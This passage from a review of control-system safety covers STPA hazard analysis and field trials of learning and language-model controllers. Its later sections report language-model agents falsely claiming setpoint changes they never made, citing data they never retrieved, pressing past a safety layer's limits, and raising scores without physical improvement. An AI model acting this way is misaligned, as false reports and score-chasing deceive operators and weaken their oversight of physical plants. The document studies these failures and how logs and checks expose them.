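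Intent specifications are meant to keep the reasons for a design from being lost in this way. They arrange a system's documents in levels, from the system's purpose and constraints, through design principles and required behaviour, down to code and hardware. Links between the levels let an engineer trace a line of code up to the reason for it, or a changed assumption down to everything that depends on it. In the steam plant described earlier, the pressure setpoint would come with a note of what its back-off has to cover. Engineers still have to keep these links up to date, which takes discipline in a plant that keeps changing for decades.

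### The formal version and conflicts between goals

Requirements need checking against one another. For example, a controller could satisfy the time limit on insulin by stopping insulin altogether whenever a reading is late, which could leave the patient with too little. Thomas gives STPA a mathematical form that lets a program search for such conflicts.

Take one controller and one command. Let $\text{HP}(h,c)$ be true if giving the command in context $c$ causes hazard $h$, and let $\text{HNP}(h,c)$ be true if withholding it does. $R(c)$ is true if the controller must give the command in that context. A safe set of requirements then obeys two rules:

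$$\text{HP}(h,c)\Rightarrow \neg R(c),\qquad \text{HNP}(h,c)\Rightarrow R(c)$$

The controller must withhold the command in any context where giving it is hazardous, and give it in any context where withholding it is hazardous. A program can work out $R$ for every context unless giving and withholding the command are both hazardous in the same one, in which case neither choice is safe.

Thomas (2013), in a dissertation of the same title, applied this to the main steam isolation valve in a nuclear power plant with a pressurised water reactor. The reactor heats water in one circuit, and a steam generator uses that heat to boil water in a second. Closing the valve contains a leak but also removes the reactor's normal route for losing heat. Whether to close it depends on four conditions: a ruptured tube in the steam generator, a leak in the feedwater pipe, a leak in the steam line, and whether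 other systems can provide enough cooling. Each can be true or false, which makes 16 contexts.

| Rupture or leak? | Other cooling adequate? | Contexts | Is closing hazardous? | Is leaving it open hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 1 | Yes, it shuts the reactor down needlessly | No |
| No | No | 1 | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | 7 | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | 7 | Yes | Yes |

The last row contains seven conflicts. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reports that earlier safety analyses of the valve may not have covered these contexts. The group provisionally assumed that the valve should stay open if only a tube had ruptured, accepting radioactive contamination of the second circuit in exchange for cooling, and should close if either pipe leaked. The whole table then reduces to one rule: the valve should close if either pipe leaks, or if a tube has ruptured and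 other cooling is adequate. Existing controllers took no account of other cooling and might close the valve after any rupture. Thomas leaves the final choice to specialists, so the answer may change, but the case shows that the method can expose a neglected question.

The same check works for ordinary goals. The program reports a conflict if a function requires a command in a context where that command would lead to a hazard. At Sayano-Shushenskaya, the power request called for an output from Unit 2 that the vibration zones ruled out. In the Iberian blackout, two safety goals conflicted because the trips that protected individual plants raised the voltage for the rest.

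A program can settle some conflicts by ranking the hazards and choosing the least serious, but Thomas considers it generally unacceptable to design a system that causes a hazard on purpose, and he prefers to change the design. For example, an insulin pump user's glucose may be low after several hours without insulin. More insulin would lower it further, while continuing to withhold insulin risks ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The person may need both insulin and sugar, but the pump can supply only insulin. A better design would therefore prompt the user to eat and to check for ketoacidosis.

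This check can miss conflicts that arise from a lack of information. For the isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, a broken pipe and an intact one are two contexts, each with a safe action, but a detector without power could not distinguish them. Analysts would find the conflict only if they included "condition of the pipe unknown" as a context or asked in the scenario step what happens when the detector fails.

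### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson's chapter in *An STPA Primer* reports several comparisons, including one from medicine and one from nuclear power.

| System | Older methods | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Blood gas analyser, recalled after a serious incident | A team spent a year on an FMEA and found 75 hazardous scenarios, but not the one behind the recall | One person found 175 scenarios in two weeks, nine of which led to the behaviour behind the recall |
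| Nuclear plant design, in a comparison run by EPRI | Experts applied fault trees, event trees, FMEA and other methods, and none found the scenario of a real accident at a plant of that design | Experts in STPA found it |

The difference for the blood gas analyser is large, but the counts are hard to compare because one analyst may list as three scenarios what another lists as one. The analysis comes from Vincent Balgos's master's thesis at MIT, where Leveson taught. If Balgos knew why the device had been recalled, he could find the scenario behind the recall more easily than the original team could. The time saved may also be smaller than it looks, because an analyst working on a finished device does not have to keep up with design changes.

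EPRI's comparison is better evidence because the institute did not invent STPA, experts in each technique applied it, and the analysts did not know about the accident. But the comparison tested only one accident, and Leveson's summary does not give the number of hazards each team found. EPRI also concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards of digital control. Sandia National Laboratories then combined STPA with fault trees in a process called HAZCADS.

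Outside these two fields, the Japanese space agency applied STPA to a cargo spacecraft. The analysis found everything in the existing fault tree, as well as further hazards, mostly in software and design. Leveson and Thomas helped write the study.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a larger evaluation run by aviation regulators. Specialists from the US, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the UN's aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already undergone standard analysis. They were told what had gone wrong with those systems in service only after they had applied the method. The specialists found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked, and recommended that their organisations adopt STPA.

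More than 80% of the participants had worked in certification and safety assessment, so they knew the standard methods well. But the evaluation was not independent of the method's developers. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the automation problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. That belief is weak evidence, because they formed it after two crashes had made those problems famous.

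The comparisons make it likely that STPA finds hazards that failure-based methods miss. They don't show how many more it finds, or whether engineers with no connection to its developers would do as well. To measure that, researchers could randomly assign similar teams to use STPA or FMEA on the same unreleased device, then check which teams' lists included the problems that later turned up in service.

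### Cost, judgement and where to stop

The reported figures suggest that the analysis itself takes little time, which matters because companies may object to adding another one. Two people spent three months applying STPA to the US missile defence system. They found so many flaws that repairs delayed deployment by six months, so most of the time went on repairs. Training takes additional time. In two one-day workshops, engineers who learned the method in the morning found new flaws in their own systems that afternoon, but Thomas (2024) says that proficiency takes practice with a qualified instructor.

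A harder objection is that the result depends on who does the analysis. The formal version reduces this problem, because a program lists every combination of the chosen conditions and the engineers only cross out the harmless ones. The table can be very long, since ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 rows. Merging rows in which a condition makes no difference shortens it a great deal, and analysts can also start with broad categories, such as "emergency" instead of separate columns for fire, smoke and gas.

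The engineers still choose the losses and conditions, and the program cannot add a loss or condition that nobody considered. In Thomas's train example, doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop do not count as hazardous, because the list of losses covers only injuries. If the railway also listed stranded passengers as a loss, the same row would be marked hazardous.

The cases in earlier sections suggest where the questions help and where they don't. For the breathing machines in SERVE-HF, asking when added pressure support is harmful leads quickly to the case of a patient who is already breathing enough. An analyst could have asked this before the trial, although only measurements on patients could have shown how dangerous the machines' minimum support was. For the turbine at Sayano-Shushenskaya, the questions cover a command that is late or lasts too long, but none is about how often a command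 is given. An analyst would have had to add "has already crossed the rough zone many times" to the list of contexts.

Critics can also object that the method has no rule for when to stop looking for scenarios. Thomas notes that fault trees have the same weakness, and that people often stop where the causes become complicated, which may be where the important ones are. Analysts can tell when the table of unsafe commands is complete because every row has an answer. For the scenarios behind those commands, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure to guide beginners who get stuck and help reviewers spot gaps.

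It may be more practical to stop listing the causes of a failure once a safeguard works whatever the cause. In the chemical reactor, a water valve might fail to open because of dirt, a broken motor or a lost signal. A flow meter that confirms water is running before the catalyst valve opens protects against all of these.

STPA also gives no probabilities. Thomas considers this a strength, because a 10% chance that a requirement is wrong only means that the engineers have not finished checking it. This is persuasive for a missing rule, which they can add, but less so for a case like the condenser at Fukushima, where the right design depends on which danger is more likely. A company with 175 scenarios and a limited budget also needs a way to decide which to address first.

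### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on physiologic closed-loop control (2023) covers devices that adjust a treatment automatically from measurements of the patient. It recommends that manufacturers analyse the hazards of the whole system, including its users, and plan for what happens when automatic control has to stop. The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 sets requirements for developing such controllers. These include a fallback mode, which the device enters when it can no longer control safely, and measures of performance, such as how far the controlled variable overshoots its target. The performance measures assess how well a device reaches its target. The SERVE-HF machines reached theirs, so these measures would not have revealed that the target was a poor guide to survival.

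In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using artificial intelligence in operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes. The agencies advise operators to make sure that people can oversee the system and that it fails safely. Operators who follow this advice would still need a hazard analysis to decide which results those people should watch for.

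Regulation can also discourage companies from reporting what they find. The specialists in Thomas and Van Houdt's evaluation said that companies have little reason to show regulators the results of a stronger method. If the analysis reveals new problems, certification may take longer, while a competitor that used an older method does not face the same questions. The specialists also said there was too little guidance on when to accept new methods and when to reject old ones. They wanted regulators to gain their own experience with methods such as STPA, without waiting for companies to volunteer results.

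## Field trials: learning and language-model controllers in real plants

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learning controller that ran the cooling plants of two sites for about three months each. One was a university campus, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. DeepMind and Google tested the controller with Trane, which supplies building control systems.

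In each plant, refrigeration machines called chillers cool water, which is pumped to where it can take heat out of the indoor air. Cooling towers then release the heat outdoors. Normally a rule-based program decides which machines run and at what setpoints. The learning controller, BCOOLER, took over most of these decisions and revised them every five minutes. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use, so everything else the managers wanted had to be set as constraints.

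### Turning managers' wishes into constraints

Facility managers could easily say whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. After many discussions, the team had 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on sensor readings. An action constraint might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42 °F (about 6 °C), and the program could guarantee this by never sending a higher value. The program could only predict whether the water would stay below 45 °F (about 7 °C), because that also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building.

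Small violations of the sensor limits were tolerable and would normally be handled with soft constraints that penalize them. But the team found it very hard to get anyone to specify the penalty values, so they instead discarded any action that seemed likely to break a limit.

Some constraints turned out to be too strict. Sometimes they conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action, and sometimes they prohibited sensible actions that the old rule-based program had taken. The team relaxed the constraints in such cases.

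This way of correcting constraints works only for limits that are too tight, which show up as a missing action or a lost saving. If nobody thought to set a limit, somebody has to notice that the result is bad.

One of the managers' rules was that chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Sayano-Shushenskaya had lacked this kind of limit on how often something happens. BCOOLER's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so it could not predict whether the plant would need a chiller again an hour later. The team therefore wrote separate rules for how many chillers to run and left the other decisions to the learned model.

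### Screening actions and handing back control

At each step the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the action constraints. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, then predicted the energy use and the constrained readings for each combination. Where the ten disagreed, the program treated the prediction as less reliable. It kept an action only if

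$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction for a reading, $\sigma$ the spread of the ten predictions, $u$ the limit, and $\alpha$ a caution factor, set to 1. The following made-up figures are for a water limit of 45 °F:

| Action | Average prediction (°F) | Spread (°F) | Sum (°F) | Predicted power (kW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.5 | 0.2 | 43.7 | 430 | Kept |
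| B | 44.0 | 0.3 | 44.3 | 410 | Kept and chosen |
| C | 44.6 | 0.7 | 45.3 | 395 | Discarded |
| D | 45.2 | 0.1 | 45.3 | 390 | Discarded |

Action C would probably have been fine, but the networks' predictions for it differed too much for it to pass the screening. In 5% of decisions, the controller tried a promising action whose effect was uncertain, to learn from it, but it chose only from actions that had passed the screening.

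The screening depends on the model's accuracy, and early versions had a serious fault. The rule-based program had nearly always used the same settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use from weather and load and ignore the settings. Their average error was still low. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected.

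The old program ran by default, and BCOOLER took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old program automatically if a reading went past its limit by more than a tolerated amount or if BCOOLER had no permitted action left. Either company could also take BCOOLER out of service if it was uneasy about the system's choices. In each case, a person had to flip the switch again to put BCOOLER back in control.

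### Savings of 9% and 13%

BCOOLER and the rule-based program ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It broke the sensor limits about as often as the rule-based program.

The comparison is careful, but the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low demand, so they would probably be smaller in a hot summer. However, engineers had tuned the rule-based program beforehand, so an average plant might save more.

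The trials provide less evidence about goal divergence. The evidence that comfort did not change is that the readings stayed within the managers' limits, which are a proxy for comfort. The reward also covered only the cooling plant. If warmer water made fans elsewhere in the building use more electricity, the 9% and 13% figures would not include it. Pan and colleagues would call that a scope error. The results don't show that this happened, but metering the whole building would have shown whether it did.

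Another example shows how closely a learning controller follows the reading that defines its limit. The supply water had a limit of 45 °F, measured by the main sensor on the supply pipe. At one point the chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, so a chiller set to 45 produced water that the main sensor read as 43. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47, which saved energy. This was a real improvement if the main sensor was accurate, but if it read 2 °F too low, the old setpoint had been right by luck and BCOOLER made the water too warm.

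### Google's data centres and later use

Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one that controls cooling in Google's own data centres. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts the two building trials as field evidence for reinforcement learning, but not as a broad and lasting rollout. He does not count the data centres unless a public first-hand source shows that they are run by reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

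The two methods are hard to distinguish here. BCOOLER predicts energy use over the next 15 minutes and picks the best action, which an engineer might reasonably call predictive control with a learned model. The label matters little for goal divergence, since both methods search for a high score. It matters more to a buyer who wants to know whether the method has a long service record.

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that MPC and reinforcement learning have performed well in tests, mostly simulated ones, but that few buildings use them routinely. Operators can't interpret or override controllers whose workings they can't see. Equipment names and records differ from building to building, so connecting a controller often costs more than it is expected to save. It is also hard to settle who is liable.

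### Goals stated in words

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions. When it acts as a controller, the operator can state the goal in a prompt instead of a formula. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, tried this in a greenhouse about half a metre wide, with a 100-watt heater, a fan and a live plant. The model, GPT-4o, received the current, outside and target temperatures and output a heater level and a fan setting.

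In one prompt, the controller was told to match the target temperature exactly. In another, it was told that accuracy was the second priority and that "the first priority is to have a minimal usage of the fan". All versions of the controller used the fan less with the second prompt. Versions that could test their choices on a predictive model changed the most. They also missed the target temperature by more when it fell, because the fan was the main means of cooling.

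A formula for the same wish might minimise

$$|T - T_{\text{target}}| + \lambda \times (\text{fan use})$$

where fan use is 1 when the fan is on. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the controller runs the fan only if that brings the temperature more than 0.5 °C closer to the target. The prompt contains no such number. Read as a strict ranking, it would keep the fan off for good, because no use at all is the minimum. Read as a preference, it leaves the exchange rate to the language model. An operator could find out what rate the model applies only by watching it in many situations, and would have to check again after every update of the model.

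An operator who instructs a controller in words can change its priorities without retuning it, and can also explain what the target is for, which a PID formula cannot include. Both of these prompts asked for a temperature without giving a reason, although there was a plant in the box.

In another test, the model was supposed to look up past data before deciding how to warm the greenhouse from 28.4 to 31 °C. The lookup failed, but the model still set the heater to 75%, turned the fan on, and cited historical data it had not retrieved. The outside air was at 22.6 °C, so at its rated airflow the fan would have removed roughly 130 watts of heat while the heater supplied 75, and the greenhouse would have cooled.

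### Fourteen live runs in a dry-air plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change setpoints at a plant in South Korea that produces the very dry air some factories need. Their institute built the plant, and several research groups use it daily. The models worked as agents, meaning they could call software tools to read sensors and send commands.

Every command passed through a safety layer, a separate program that the agents could not change. It checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed anything, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the last one. It then carried out or refused the command and recorded the result.

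| | Humidity task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 8 | 6 |
| Goal | Raise the dew point, a measure of moisture, to between −24 and −21 °C | Raise the chamber by 0.6 °C, within a band of 0.3 to 0.9 °C |
| Setpoint the run allowed | Humidity, 3–7% | Supply air, 15–21 °C |
| Runs that reached the band | 8 | 4 |
| Time from first command to the band | 15–21 minutes | 57–65 minutes |

Both runs that missed the band started with a chamber already warmed by other experiments, so they don't show that the agents were unable to reach it. All 14 runs used language models, so the trial can't show whether a simple feedback loop would have done as well.

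The safety layer received 61 commands and refused 25 of them. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine would have exceeded a limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The 41% refusal rate is less alarming than it sounds because Joo and Kim had told the agents only the goal, so the agents had to discover the permitted setpoint and its limits by being refused. Eleven of the fifteen forbidden commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint, and the plant's guidance is to adjust that setpoint together with the supply air.

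The people who set up the run gave the agents a goal that partly conflicted with the limit on total change. Raising the supply air temperature by 1 °C warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 °C, so warming the chamber by the requested 0.6 °C takes an increase of three to four degrees. The safety layer allowed a total of three, which was enough to enter the band but hardly enough for the full rise. One agent, still pursuing the stated goal, kept requesting more after it reached the limit, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

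The refusals are still a good argument for the safety layer. Without it, the agents would have changed the chilled-water setpoint in a plant that other people use, and nobody had approved that. A fairer test of obedience would be to tell the agents the limits first and then count the violations.

### False reports

In one temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported five setpoint changes, and for four of them it gave values it described as read back from the plant. Twice it detected that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant. Agents reported changes that had not happened in at least four of the 14 runs.

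In each run with GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, 24% to 68% of the factual claims had no support in the readings available at that point. The share was 4% to 19% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's sensors before every reply. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two judges that scored the claims, including its own, but the other judge gave very similar shares for each run, so bias is less of a concern.

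These false reports are a different problem from goal divergence, and each problem shows up in a different record:

| Problem | What happens | What reveals it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal divergence | The controller meets its target, but the operator wanted something else | An independent measure of the result | A solar farm holds its power factor while the grid's voltage rises |
| False reporting | The agent's account differs from what it did | The log of commands | Five reported setpoint changes, none made |
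| Incompetence | The controller misses its own target | The controlled variable | A fan cools a greenhouse that should be warming |

In the three-hour run, the agent gave a false account and, through incompetence, failed to act. A better formula for the goal would not have helped. The safety layer's log showed that the account was false, and Joo and Kim conclude that this log should be the official record of what happened. An operator who relies on the agent's messages uses them as a proxy for the state of the plant, and in these runs that proxy was unreliable.

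Unsupported claims seemed less common when every prompt included the current readings and agents were asked again after replying without using a tool. The rate was 31% to 38% in two runs with these measures, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without them. The two runs were also shorter, so the cause is uncertain.

Better information also reduced incompetence. In a separate test on past records, four language models interpreted readings and diagnosed incidents. Each question had a tempting wrong answer, such as blaming a fault for two stops that the machine's automatic control had caused. The models avoided the most tempting error in 60.5% of trials when given only the names and units of the sensors, and in 80.2% when given a written description of the plant and lessons from its operation. Most of the gain came on questions whose answers were in the description, so it shows that the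 models could use what they read, not that they understood the plant better in general.

Where the lessons were stored also mattered. When agents could search the plant's operating journal, they called the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, so recording the reason for a setpoint is not enough if the agent has to search for it.

### Scores that rise without physical improvement

*OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' scores with an independent measure of success, which neither the cooling trials nor the dry-air runs did. The agents were language models that ran three kinds of optical experiment. In the first, the agent shapes a laser beam into a chosen pattern. In the second, it projects patterns onto an object and calculates the object's shape from how the patterns appear in a camera image. In the third, it measures a surface using interference between light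 waves.

The agents saw a performance score after each step. The researchers also calculated the true physical result, using a reference that the agents never saw. They counted every decision that raised the score by more than measurement error without improving the true result. Most of the testing took place in digital twins, which are detailed simulations of the instruments, where the agents made 7,486 valid decisions on 90 problems.

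| Instruction to the agent | Score only | Score and separate physical checks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid step | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Give priority to raising the score | 39.0% | 1.9% |

In beam shaping, for example, the score could rise while light spilled outside the intended area, because the score did not fully count the spilled light. In shape measurement, coverage could seem to grow without more usable depth readings. The physical checks reported these mismatches separately, using only measurements available during the experiment and not the hidden reference.

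To test whether extra information of any kind would have helped, Xu and colleagues combined all the departures into a single number. The share of decisions that raised only the score was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% with the combined number added, and 2.3% with separate checks. The agent can tell from a single number that something is wrong, but it also needs to know what to correct.

The checks seem to matter more than the language model. A fixed rule that received the same checks and chose steps from a ranked list used nearly as little of the experimental budget as the language models did. It used slightly less than they did under familiar conditions and slightly more under changed ones.

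Laidlaw and colleagues count behavior as reward hacking only if the result is worse than existing practice, so the percentages don't measure reward hacking by their definition. A step that raises the score without improving the experiment may only be wasted. The checks also came from people who knew which physical conditions the score left out, and an operator with a new process might not know this.

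The researchers transferred procedures chosen in the simulations to three real instruments. In the main test of shape measurement, the chosen procedure needed 60% of the available projections on average, compared with 95.8% for a standard method. The procedures were fixed before these tests, and the agents received no feedback from the hardware. The rates in the table therefore apply to simulated experiments, and nobody has yet measured how often agents chase the score on the real instruments.

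### Short runs assessed by developers

Everyone who wrote up the cooling trials worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, and Trane also supplied the program that BCOOLER was compared with. Joo and Kim tested their own method on their own institute's plant and finalized the rule for scoring false claims during the runs. Both papers report unfavorable findings, which is a reason to trust them, but an outside team might have chosen harder tasks or measured other outcomes.

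The trials were too short to detect slow damage to equipment. A setpoint change that wears out a compressor over five years would look harmless after three months, and certainly after an hour. At Sayano-Shushenskaya, a trial that covered only the first few crossings of the rough zone would have shown the controller doing its job. Energy savings show up within days, so short trials favour controllers that save energy but wear out the equipment.

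An outside team could test this without a five-year trial. It could count starts, stops and large setpoint changes under both controllers and ask the manufacturer how much these shorten the equipment's service life.

### Roles for language models in building control

Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published between 2023 and March 2026. Only four had reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use in operation. The review rated 63 studies as research only, three as close to ready for industry to adopt, and none as ready now.

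Its reasons include results that don't carry over from one type of equipment to another. Fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy at diagnosing faults from 29.5% to nearly 100% on a standard test for air-handling units, but other types of equipment needed separate training. Another system, which combined several language models, gave different recommendations when rerun on the same problem, which an operator can tolerate in a draft report but not in a valve controller.

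The review favours jobs in which a person checks the result before anything moves:

| Job | Suitable tool, according to the review |
|---|---|
| Sorting out inconsistent sensor names | Language model, supervised |
| Answering operators' questions from manuals and records | Language model, supervised |
| Helping engineers build energy models of buildings | Language model, supervised |
| Explaining or advising on a physics-based controller | Language model, supervised |
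| Fast control and short-term numerical forecasts | MPC, reinforcement learning or other conventional methods |
| Running a building without supervision | None yet; still at the research stage |

The dry-air runs came after the review's cut-off date and went further than it recommends, because the agents changed real setpoints without a person approving each change. They succeeded in 12 of 14 runs, which is some evidence that language models can handle slow, simple adjustments behind a strict safety layer. But the false reports also raise doubts about the supervised jobs, such as telling an operator what the plant did overnight. Checking each answer against the log takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.
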